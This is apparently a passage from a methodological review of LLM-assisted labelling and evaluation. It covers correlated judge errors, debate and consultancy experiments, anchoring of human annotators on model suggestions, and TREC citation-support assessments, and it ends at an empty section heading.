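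Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, come closer to measuring that risk, because they also had older human labels for the same items. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether summaries of news articles contained anything the article did not support. In a dataset of 235 summaries, the models disagreed on 20. On another 21, they agreed with each other but contradicted the human label. If the models' errors had been independent, their error rates against the human labels would have produced about 4 such cases.

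Two adjudicators then reviewed all 41 summaries. They agreed with the models on 15 of the 21, which suggests that many of the apparent shared errors were errors in the old labels. Wrong labels are a problem for every measurement of φ, because two models that both judge a mislabeled item correctly are both counted as wrong, which makes their errors look more correlated than they are. Kohli's figures may have the same problem, since a majority of 100 annotators can be narrow.

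However, the adjudicators weren't neutral. They were two of the study's authors, and they saw each model's reasons and the passage it flagged, but no explanation for the old human label. In a second, larger dataset, they agreed with the models on 55 of 63 such items. People who hadn't seen the models' reasons might have agreed with the old labels more often.

Even when judged against the adjudicators' verdicts, both models were wrong on the same 6 of the 235 summaries. If their errors had been independent, they would have both been wrong on about 1. Without the older labels, nobody would have reviewed any of the 6.

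### Debate and consultancy

Neither study compared choosing between two labels with checking one, so it is unclear whether a second opinion helps the person. Experiments on debate are the closest controlled comparison. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right.

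Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) sets out typical rules. The consultant tries to persuade the judge and may quote from a background text that the judge cannot see. It has an equal chance of having to defend the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time.

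Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy when the debaters had a source text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports the same for debates between language models. Across 953 verdicts, human judges were wrong in 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates.

In consultancies, by far the most common cause of error was that the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In debates, most errors came from weak arguments on the correct side, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. These were 2 to 3% of all verdicts in both formats, so debate did not make judges noticeably more careful. Debate helped because an opponent brought up evidence that a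 lone consultant could leave out.

Debate's advantage is less certain when there is no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a single exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of the model each defended one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words.

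| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The experiment supports debate over consultancy only weakly. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while consultancy made no clear difference. But guessing between two statements gives 50%, and the debate group started below that, so its score would have risen if people had simply guessed again. The percentages fit groups of about 90 and 80 people, and with 90 people a result of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

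Letting several people vote after a debate worked better. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Discussing the question with each other after reading the debate did not improve participants' accuracy further (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate beat consultancy, with both human judges and several kinds of model judge. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Debate does not always beat having no arguments. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which, when no information was hidden, judges who saw a debate did not consistently outperform judges who answered directly. In their own tests with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 79.0% after it, but the drop was not statistically significant.

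### Why a choice of labels is not a debate

These results favour hearing two sides over one, but choosing between two labels is different from judging a debate.

In a debate, the experimenter assigns the debaters rival answers, one of which is correct, so the judge always sees the right answer and someone defending it. Two models that label a web page aren't assigned different labels, so both can make the same mistake. When they do, neither argues for the correct label, and if people review only the pages on which the models disagree, nobody reviews that page.

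A label also contains no evidence. In the experiments with hidden text, the judges learned about the text from the debaters' quotations, and the debaters could attack each other's claims. An assessor who sees "relevant" next to "not relevant" learns only that the models disagree about the page. Much of debate's advantage came from making up for the judges' inability to read the text, so an assessor, who can usually read the page, would probably gain less from hearing two sides.

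Consultancy is also a weaker baseline than any realistic use of a single LLM judge. A consultant defends the wrong answer half the time and tries to make it convincing. In the worked example, a person who accepted every judgment from one of the models would be right 80% of the time. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore can't be taken as the expected benefit of using a second model for labelling.

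A team could borrow from debate by having a model argue against labels on which both judges agree. The person would then see an argument for the correct answer even when both judges make the same mistake, but would also have to read many bad objections to correct labels.

### When both labels are wrong

When a disagreement does reach a person, the option to reject both labels can prevent errors. In *Peerify*, the person rejected both for 26 claims in the first round and 35 in the second. If the person had been required to choose one of the two, 3 to 4% of all the labels in the dataset would have been wrong despite human review.

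Graded relevance labels make such errors easy to miss. Suppose a page recommending lemon juice for cancer deserves a 0, but one model gives it a 2 and the other gives it a 3. An assessor who has to choose between them will take the 2 and may feel that this was the strict decision. The collection then records the 2 as a human judgment. A form with all four grades would avoid this if the assessor also considered 0 and 1, but after seeing a 2 and a 3, the assessor may still settle on a grade near them.

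A wrong criterion is harder to correct, because it affects both models and often the person as well. The two rounds of *Peerify* show how much the criterion can change the labels. Suppose a reviewer complains that a method is too slow for large datasets, and the authors admit this in their reply. The claim is supported when judged by the discussion, but not determined when judged by the paper if the paper never mentions speed. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used the same 800 claims, two models and kind of human arbitration in both rounds, but the final labels matched on only 175 claims, or 22%. "Not determined" was the label for 84 claims in the discussion round and 359 in the paper round.

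Both criteria are reasonable, but they test different things. Someone who sees only a claim, the discussion and two labels will pick the label that fits the discussion, and has no reason to ask whether the paper should have been the evidence instead. Checking a sample of the agreed labels won't reveal the problem if the checkers follow the same instructions. If those instructions don't mention whether a page is true, two models, an adjudicator and a careful checker can all mark the lemon page as relevant.

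## Crowd workers reviewing suggested labels

Seeing a single model's label may influence the person who accepts or rejects it. At TREC in 2024, rankings based on the assessors' labels were closer to UMBRELA's when the assessors could see its grades, but those assessors also judged different topics, which may have contributed to the difference. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, avoided that problem by having crowd workers label the same texts with and without a model's suggestions. Workers who saw the suggestions adopted most of them.

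### The same quotes with and without suggestions

The main texts were 200 quotes from small-group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written a codebook that defined 20 themes to use as labels, such as "Getting back to normal" (as a reason for a health decision) and "Mistrust or Skepticism" (of the vaccine). Annotators read each quote and ticked every label that applied. The task is subjective, and in a preliminary round the annotators' agreement ranged from low to moderate, depending on the label.

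Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them gave it. Schroeder and colleagues compared four versions of the task:

- Control: annotators saw only the quote.
- Text: a line under the quote listed GPT-4's labels as "Suggested tags".
- Text marked as AI: the same line said that the tags came from AI.
- Pre-highlighted: GPT-4's labels were already highlighted among the answer options.

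The researchers repeated the text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They also ran a control and a GPT-4 text version on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, using a different codebook. In total, 410 people produced about 7,000 annotations, each covering all the labels for one quote.

Schroeder and colleagues hired the annotators through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them 12 dollars an hour. The annotators were native English speakers in the United States or Britain with at least some college education. Each person worked on only one version and labelled about 20 quotes, plus two check questions. The researchers pre-registered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, but they do not say whether they assigned people to the versions at random. If the groups differed from the start, this could explain small differences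 in speed or confidence, but the effect on the labels is probably too large to explain that way.

### What the suggestions changed

Schroeder and colleagues predicted that suggestions would save time, but found no sign of this. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with pre-highlighted labels, 78 to 79 with GPT-4's suggestions as text, and 91 with Llama's suggestions. On the Boston quotes, the time rose from 72 to 84 seconds. Assisted annotators also had to rate the suggestions for each quote, so the comparison doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down.

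On the New York quotes, assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. They did not do significantly better or worse on the check questions, which people failed 11.6% of the time overall. These questions were deliberately easy, with answers that nearly everyone had agreed on in the preliminary round, so they could show whether someone had misunderstood the task but not whether they were following the suggestions on difficult quotes.

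The labels changed much more. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that annotators also gave, depending on how many of the five annotators had to agree. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Annotators who gave the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

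Pre-highlighting produced the highest share of unanimous labels, at 38%. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI made no notable difference to how helpful people found them. When Llama supplied the suggestions, 65% of the labels it proposed were also chosen by a majority of annotators.

Majority voting may have magnified the effect. It is good at removing random mistakes, but it strengthens an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction. If each of five annotators independently has a 45% chance of giving a certain label, at least three will give it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, at least three will give it 84% of the time. A 25-point increase in each person's chance of giving the label therefore becomes a 43-point increase in the chance that it is the final label.

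Such shifts could also change what a researcher concludes about the community. Without suggestions, the annotators found 4 quotes in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. With GPT-4's suggestions as text, they found 19, and this motivation tied for second with the wish to get back to normal.

### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

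Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones, which they treat as the ground truth. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the ground truth also contains. Recall is the share of ground-truth labels that the model also gave. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

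It is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a model gives the label "Employers" to 20 quotes. Five unassisted people, by majority vote, also give it to 20 quotes, but only 9 quotes get it from both. Precision and recall are both 9/20, so F1 is 0.45.

Now the same people see the model's suggestions. Of the 11 quotes that only the model had labelled "Employers", they accept the label on 8. They also leave the label out on 5 of the 11 quotes where only they had given it, since the model doesn't suggest it there. The people now give the label to 23 quotes, 17 of which match the model's. Precision rises to 17/20 and recall to 17/23, so F1 is 0.79. The model's labels haven't changed, but its F1 has risen by 0.34 because the ground truth now matches them more closely.

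The actual results were similar. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority judgment of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against that of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. For one label, covering health education by community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A score of 0.20 suggests that GPT-4 and the annotators understood the label differently, but anyone who saw only the 0.76 would have no reason to suspect this.

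Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a model on labels it has influenced is not standard practice. But it could easily happen by accident. One team might have a model pre-label a dataset, ask people to approve the labels and publish the result as human-verified. Another team might later test the same model on that dataset, which would be circular even though a person had approved every label. A different model could benefit too. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (F1 of 0.62) more closely than either matched the unassisted annotators, so labels influenced by GPT-4 would probably raise Llama's score as well.

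### When agreement stops being evidence

Researchers usually check human labels by measuring how well the annotators agree. If two people read a quote separately and both tick "Employers", something in the quote probably prompted them. That reasoning fails if both were shown "Employers" as a suggestion, because the suggestion could have caused the agreement. In the extreme case, five people who accept every suggestion without reading the quotes will agree perfectly.

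The rise in unanimous labels from 8% to as much as 38% therefore doesn't show that the labels became more reliable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of earlier studies that treated agreement as evidence of good labels after people had reviewed a machine's suggestions. It also cites a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot, in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected suggested labels than when they worked without suggestions. Adding annotators doesn't cancel out systematic errors.

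### Anchoring or learning?

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the shift to anchoring, the pull of a value seen first, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how far 312 people's estimates moved from such a value towards the truth. The estimates moved about half the distance when people saw the value before the relevant information, and about two-thirds when they saw it afterwards.

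Suggested labels may anchor people by changing what they look for. Someone who sees the tag "Health Education & Support" suggested may reread the quote, find a passing mention of a clinic and decide that it counts. Without the suggestion, they might never have considered that label. Suggestions can also draw attention away from labels that the model left out.

But this could also be an improvement. The annotators had to keep 20 definitions in mind, and the suggestions may have reminded them of labels they would otherwise have missed. Schroeder and colleagues also raise the possibility that suggestions help new annotators learn a complex task. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which studied labelling texts by what they reveal about the speaker, gives some support. When annotators gave a label it was usually correct, but for most labels they found only around half of the cases. A model caught some of the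 cases they had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. But the estimate of half comes mainly from texts on which the model and the annotators disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how much people miss in general.

The data from Schroeder and colleagues can't rule out either explanation, partly because they used the unassisted majority as the reference. If suggestions helped people notice correct labels that the unassisted majority had missed, those corrections would count as errors. Greater confidence doesn't show which explanation is right either, since people may feel more confident when they have learned something or when a suggestion agrees with them.

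Several tests could separate anchoring from learning:

- Add suggestions that are known to be wrong. People who have learned the codebook should reject most of them, while anchored people will accept many.
- Remove the suggestions after 20 quotes. Learning should last for at least a while, whereas the pull of a particular suggestion should disappear.
- Compare assisted and unassisted labels with those of people who know the codebook well, such as the community workers who wrote it.
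- Compare people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with people who saw Llama's. If both groups learned the same codebook, they should give similar labels even where the two models disagree.

Schroeder and colleagues have released their annotations, so other researchers could try the last test without a new experiment. The published averages are not enough for it. Both assisted groups matched their own model at 0.79, while the models matched each other at only 0.62. This could happen if the two groups followed different models, or if both learned the same correct labels from models that made different mistakes.

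### Suggestions that are known to be wrong

Beck and colleagues ran something close to the first test, on a task with objective answers. They showed 2,784 crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value, supposedly found by an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers chose the values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on real errors by language models.

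Workers caught 82% of the wrong values with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Most workers were therefore not approving everything they saw. They mainly missed errors that required understanding the criterion, and people applying a codebook of overlapping themes constantly need that kind of understanding.

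Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. Workers who didn't understand the rules might have chosen the wrong value even without a suggestion.

Requiring some workers to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion led them to reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for workers without this requirement). A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical workers, who rejected more correct values.

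### Judging before or after the machine

Seeing a machine's verdict might anchor people less if they make their own judgment first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain, none of them legal professionals, read testimony about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. For each defendant, all the testimony pointed the same way. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment for two defendants and the wrong one for the third.

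Agudo and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two orders. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. The table shows how many people correctly judged the defendant the AI got wrong.

| Order | Own judgment | Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment |
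|---|---|---|
| Person first | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| AI first | 36.8% | 34.2% |

Judging first clearly helped, but much of the advantage disappeared once people saw the AI's wrong assessment. The remaining difference (43.2% versus 34.2%) was not statistically significant. People who had judged the case correctly on their own moved away from the right answer when they had to respond to the AI.

Only 25 of the 150 people gave the same wrong assessment as the AI, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium", halfway between the assessment the testimony supported and the AI's. Counting only how often people accepted a wrong verdict would have missed most of the harm. The form may have contributed, since "medium" is an obvious choice for someone who has to modify "high".

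The first experiment also found a benefit when the AI was right. Among people who saw its assessment first, 63.2% judged both of the other defendants correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment was pre-registered and had 260 participants, nine defendants and a guilt scale from 0 to 100. It found the harm again, but did not clearly find the benefit. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who saw the AI's assessment first gave an average guilt rating of 28.2, compared with 18.1 for those who judged first. Once both groups had to confirm or modify the wrong assessments, their results were again almost the same. In the person-first group, 31.3% were right about all three defendants on whom the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% in the other group.

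A team that wants independent human labels therefore has to save each annotator's first judgment before showing the model's label, and should keep that judgment even if the annotator later revises it. *WhoSaidIt* had annotators give their first judgment before seeing the model's output, partly because of Schroeder and colleagues' findings.

### Experts and factual tasks

Schroeder and colleagues note that they deliberately chose an ambiguous task and that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence. They expect that experts or people with ties to the community might behave differently.

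In one study of experts, a model's suggestions saved time and had less influence than they had on the crowd workers. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied annotators of the Global Terrorism Database, who read news reports and record facts such as the country, the target and the number of people killed. The experts used the model's suggestions about 60% of the time, and their own answers matched the model's more than 55% of the time when they couldn't see its suggestions. These two percentages measure slightly different things, but they are much closer than the 40% and 81–87% among the crowd workers. The experts used the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40% of the time, because the instructions for "location" were vague. They agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions. Gu and colleagues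 count this as a benefit, but anchoring on the suggestions would also increase agreement.

Suggestions reduced the experts' time by 25%. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), a small test on labelling opinions in text, they cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators needed about 50% more time when the model's labels were hidden. Their agreement with the model fell only slightly, but the check covered just 40 texts. The conflicting results on time may come from differences in the work. A suggestion can save an expert from searching several news reports for a death toll. The crowd workers who labelled the New York and Boston quotes still had to read a short text and go through the same list of boxes, and the suggestions gave them more to read.

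Experts are swayed by suggestions too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, then revised it after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Averaging two equally good estimates is often sensible, so moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is a mistake if people move just as far when the AI is wrong.

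*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people are not good enough at telling right advice from wrong. It compared the usual arrangement, in which a person accepts or rejects an AI's recommendation, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Judging separately was more accurate in every dataset.

This is similar to having two models label everything and a person settle the disagreements, except that a person replaces one of the models. Mistakes that the person and the AI share still go unnoticed, but the AI can no longer cause them by influencing the person. The drawback is that someone has to judge every item from scratch and disputed items need a second person, so a team that turned to a model to save labour would end up paying for more labour.

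## Trained assessors correcting a model's labels on citations

NIST trains its assessors for each task, unlike the crowd workers who adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. For TREC's RAG track in 2024, these assessors also corrected a model's labels for whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, which is a narrower question than relevance. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the corrected labels with labels that assessors gave from scratch. The assessors agreed with the model on 56% of the labels when they couldn't see its verdict and on 72% when they could. Some of the labels given from scratch were plainly wrong, so it isn't obvious which set is better.

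### Judging a citation

An assessor read one sentence from a system's answer and one passage that it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose a label:

- Full support: the passage backs everything in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage backs some of the sentence but not the rest.
- No support: the passage is completely irrelevant and backs no part of the sentence.

A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the budget allowed judging only the first. The evaluation covered up to 45 submissions on each of 36 topics.

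The model was GPT-4o. Its prompt contained descriptions of the three labels, a warning that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies, and an instruction to return only a label. The assessors gave 6,742 labels on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and 4,165 on the other 14 topics by post-editing them. GPT-4o gave no explanations, so an assessor who wanted to know the reason for a label had to look for it in the passage.

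One answer about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships claimed that maturity had made her "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices". The cited article described her break-up with Jake Gyllenhaal and quoted a source who said she had been inexperienced but was now "way less naive". The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o's label fits the definitions better, since the article supports the part about naivety.

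### Calculating kappa from the label totals

The exact agreement and the label totals are enough to calculate Cohen's kappa.

| | Full | Partial | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, from scratch | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 | 6,742 |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 6,742 |
| Assessors, post-editing | 1,812 | 1,076 | 1,277 | 4,165 |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 2,045 | 1,330 | 790 | 4,165 |

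From scratch, the assessors used "full support" for 40.8% of the pairs and GPT-4o used it for 46.1%. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "full" on 0.408 × 0.461 = 18.8% of the pairs. Adding the same product for the other two labels gives the chance agreement:

pₑ = 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 ≈ 0.34

κ = (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.33

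For post-editing:

pₑ = 0.435 × 0.491 + 0.258 × 0.319 + 0.307 × 0.190 ≈ 0.35

κ = (0.72 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.57

The 0.33 is close to the agreement GPT-4o had reached with NIST's assessors on four-grade relevance labels. The increase to 0.57 is large, and a different mix of labels doesn't explain it, because chance agreement hardly changed.

The assessors were stricter than GPT-4o in both conditions, as they were on relevance in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. When they labeled from scratch, they assigned "no support" to 35% of the pairs, compared with GPT-4o's 18%. When they edited GPT-4o's labels, the figures were 31% and 19%. The gap narrowed from 17 points to 12, so the assessors did not become as lenient as the model even when they saw its labels.

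### Where the extra agreement came from

A shorter conference version, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), breaks the results down by pairs of labels. From its percentages one can work out how often the assessors gave the same label as GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
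| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

The biggest change was for passages that GPT-4o labelled "partial support". When the assessors couldn't see that label, they chose "no support" (42%) more often than "partial support". The definitions may partly explain this. A passage about Taylor Swift's break-ups that backs nothing in the sentence isn't "completely irrelevant", but it doesn't give partial support either. Thakur and colleagues list among GPT-4o's typical errors a tendency to choose "partial support" when the passage shares the sentence's theme but none of its content.

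Large disagreements, where one judge said "full" and the other said "none", were about as common with post-editing (7.6% of the pairs) as from scratch (7.4%). One-step disagreements were less common with post-editing (20%) than from scratch (37%). The assessors seem to have accepted GPT-4o's label when the choice was close and overruled it when they thought it was badly wrong. Thakur and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

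Agreement on rankings, by contrast, was lower with post-editing than from scratch. To score a run, the organisers counted full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision averages these values over the citations, while weighted recall averages them over all the sentences, including those without a citation. An answer with one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one uncited sentence gets a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5. Kendall's tau between the assessors' ranking of the runs and GPT-4o's was 0.88 for precision and 0.89 for recall from scratch, but 0.79 and 0.82 with post-editing. The drop is weak evidence of any effect of post-editing, because it probably arose from averaging over 14 topics instead of 22, which makes the scores noisier.

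### Anchoring or correction of careless reading

The different topics also complicate the comparison of labels. GPT-4o used the disputed label "partial support" slightly less often on the post-edited topics. If the assessors had agreed with each of its labels at the rates seen when labeling from scratch, overall agreement on these topics would have been about 57.5%, so the mix of labels explains only one or two of the 16 points by which agreement rose. The topics may also have differed in ways the totals don't show, such as how hard the passages were to read.

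Anchoring, which Schroeder and colleagues suspected in their crowd workers, could explain the rest. An assessor unsure whether to choose "none" or "partial" may settle for "partial" because the model chose it. But seeing the model's label could also have led the assessor to reread a passage they had read too quickly.

Assessors did sometimes read carelessly. One chose "no support" for a claim that Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19, although the cited passage gave both ages as 19 and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. An assessor also made the opposite error, giving "full support" to a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles after Conor Kennedy that the passage didn't back, perhaps because the assessor already knew the story.

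If post-editing had mainly helped assessors find supporting text they would otherwise have missed, there should have been fewer pairs that GPT-4o labelled "full" and the assessor labelled "none", because seeing "full support" gave assessors a reason to look again. These pairs made up 5.9% of all pairs when assessors labelled from scratch and 6.3% when they post-edited. This counts against missed text as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, since GPT-4o may have made more bad mistakes on the post-edited topics.

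### An independent person re-judges 537 disagreements

To find out which labels were right, Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all. An independent person and Llama 3.1 405B each judged them from scratch, and Llama used the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| Independent person's label | From-scratch topics | Post-edited topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-4o's | 51% | 52% |
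| Same as the NIST assessor's | 31% | 37% |
| Different from both | 18% | 11% |

The independent person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the NIST assessors. On topics the assessors labeled from scratch, kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. On topics where the assessors corrected the model's labels, it was 0.27 and 0.07. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

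The way the sample was drawn lowers these kappa values, so a kappa of −0.03 does not necessarily mean that the assessors labelled at random. The sample contains only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so whenever the independent person agreed with one, they disagreed with the other. It leaves out the 56% of from-scratch pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label. Nobody re-judged those pairs, so the overall accuracy of either judge is unknown.

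The sample does give an estimate of the difference between GPT-4o and the assessors. Their labels were identical on the missing pairs, so those pairs add nothing to the difference. On the other 44%, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o 20 percentage points more often than with the assessors. Across all the from-scratch pairs, that gap would therefore have been about 9 points (0.44 × 20).

That makes GPT-4o better only if the independent person applied the right standard, and this person was unusually lenient. This person chose "full support" for 50% of the sample, whereas the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% and both models had chosen "partial support" for about half. Someone who marked everything "full support" without reading would have matched GPT-4o on 36% of the from-scratch disagreements and the assessors on 24%, because GPT-4o is more generous. Kappa, which corrects for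 this, is still higher for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether a strict or a lenient standard of support is correct. A second independent person might have been as strict as the assessors.

Llama agreed with GPT-4o more closely, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch topics and 0.46 on the post-edited ones, compared with −0.20 and −0.06 for the assessors. This agreement adds little evidence, because different models often make the same mistakes. Both models rarely chose "no support" in this sample, which could be a shared bias.

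### Did the assessors give in at the right moments?

The re-judged sample also allows a rough test of anchoring. Disagreement fell from 44 to 28 in every 100 pairs, so if the topics were comparable, the assessors accepted GPT-4o's label on about 16 of the 44 pairs they would otherwise have disputed. If they did so because they reread the passage and found their own mistakes, they would have accepted the label mainly where GPT-4o was right, and the remaining disputes would be mostly ones where it was wrong. If they accepted labels regardless of who was right, GPT-4o would be right in the same share of the remaining disputes as before.

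| Remaining disagreements | Expected if assessors gave in only where GPT-4o was right | Expected if they gave in regardless | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person sides with GPT-4o | 23% | 51% | 52% |
| Independent person sides with the assessor | 49% | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 28% | 18% | 11% |

This assumes that the independent person's label is correct. If so, the observed figures are much closer to what we would expect if assessors accepted GPT-4o's label whether or not it was right, which supports anchoring as the explanation. Anchoring may still have improved the labels. Under the same assumption, an assessor who switched to GPT-4o's label at random would have corrected a mistake in 51% of cases and introduced one in 31%.

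The result could also mean that the independent person and the assessors had different standards. Assessors who overruled GPT-4o had seen its label and presumably checked the passage again, so oversight is a less convincing explanation for the disputes that remained. The independent person still sided with GPT-4o on most of them, which would make sense if the assessors were consistently stricter about citations than both the independent person and GPT-4o. Some from-scratch labels, such as the one about Joe Jonas, are wrong by any standard, but we can't tell from the sample how many of the others are.

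A better experiment would randomly assign the same sentence–passage pairs to different assessors, with and without the model's label. At least two assessors should judge each pair from scratch, to show how much trained people disagree when they haven't seen the label. Some of the visible labels should be deliberately wrong, like the values that Beck and colleagues showed their crowd workers. Several people who don't know where the labels came from should then judge a random sample of all the pairs, including those everyone agreed on. If post-editing corrects careless reading, the assisted labels should be more accurate than those made from scratch where the model was right, and no less accurate where it was wrong.

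### Later evaluations of citations

In the 2024 guidelines of the TREC RAG Track, the organisers planned for assessors to review a model's judgments of support, but in 2025 they had people and a model judge separately. Upadhyay and colleagues report that NIST's assessors and GPT-OSS 120B both labelled citations for 17 queries. The two rankings were similar and had the same run at the top, but the model gave almost every run a higher score, often by 0.1 to 0.2. The difference varied between runs, and one run ranked 17th on weighted recall under the assessors' labels but 6th under the model's.

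*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes another TREC track, on writing reports from news in several languages, which kept models out of the assessors' work on the shorter reports to avoid biasing the assessors. The track needed 25,032 citation labels, but the assessors supplied only 17,071 because of a mistake in distributing the work. GPT-5 Mini filled in the rest. On 1,000 pairs that people had already judged, its precision and recall were both about 0.81, so it called citations supported about as often as the assessors did. Not all model judges, then, share the leniency seen in GPT-4o and GPT-OSS.

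RAGTIME counted a citation as supported only if the support was full, which removes the difficult boundary between "partial" and "none". Merging those two labels in the 2024 data would raise agreement from 56% to 74% when assessors labeled from scratch, and from 72% to 82% when they edited the model's labels.

The organisers also checked a small sample of the assessors' labels themselves, and agreed with the assessors about as much as GPT-5 Mini did. Some of the disagreement between models and assessors may therefore be the kind that usually occurs between two people. Llama 3 70B, a weaker model used for the track's automatic evaluation, did worse. It was more generous than the assessors, and its ranking of runs by sentence support had a tau of only 0.66 with the mostly human ranking.

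*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a participant's paper, reports that in TREC's 2025 track on biomedical answers, Llama-3-70B judged all the runs and NIST's assessors judged eight. None of these evaluations repeated the comparison between post-editing and judging from scratch. TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 exercise that compares different kinds of LLM judges with manual labelling, is open for submissions until 14 October 2026. It allows semi-automatic entries, so a team could submit labels that people had corrected, but its main task is to predict each system's score, not to measure how seeing a label affects an assessor's judgment.

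## What an explanation adds when people check a model's verdict

The assessors who corrected GPT-4o's labels at TREC saw no reasons for them. Reasons might have helped them tell good labels from bad ones, or might have made the bad labels more convincing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts with an AI's help, reports both effects. People judged better when they saw quotations that the AI had collected from the web. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better still where the AI was right, but much worse where it was wrong.

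### Nine kinds of help with checking facts

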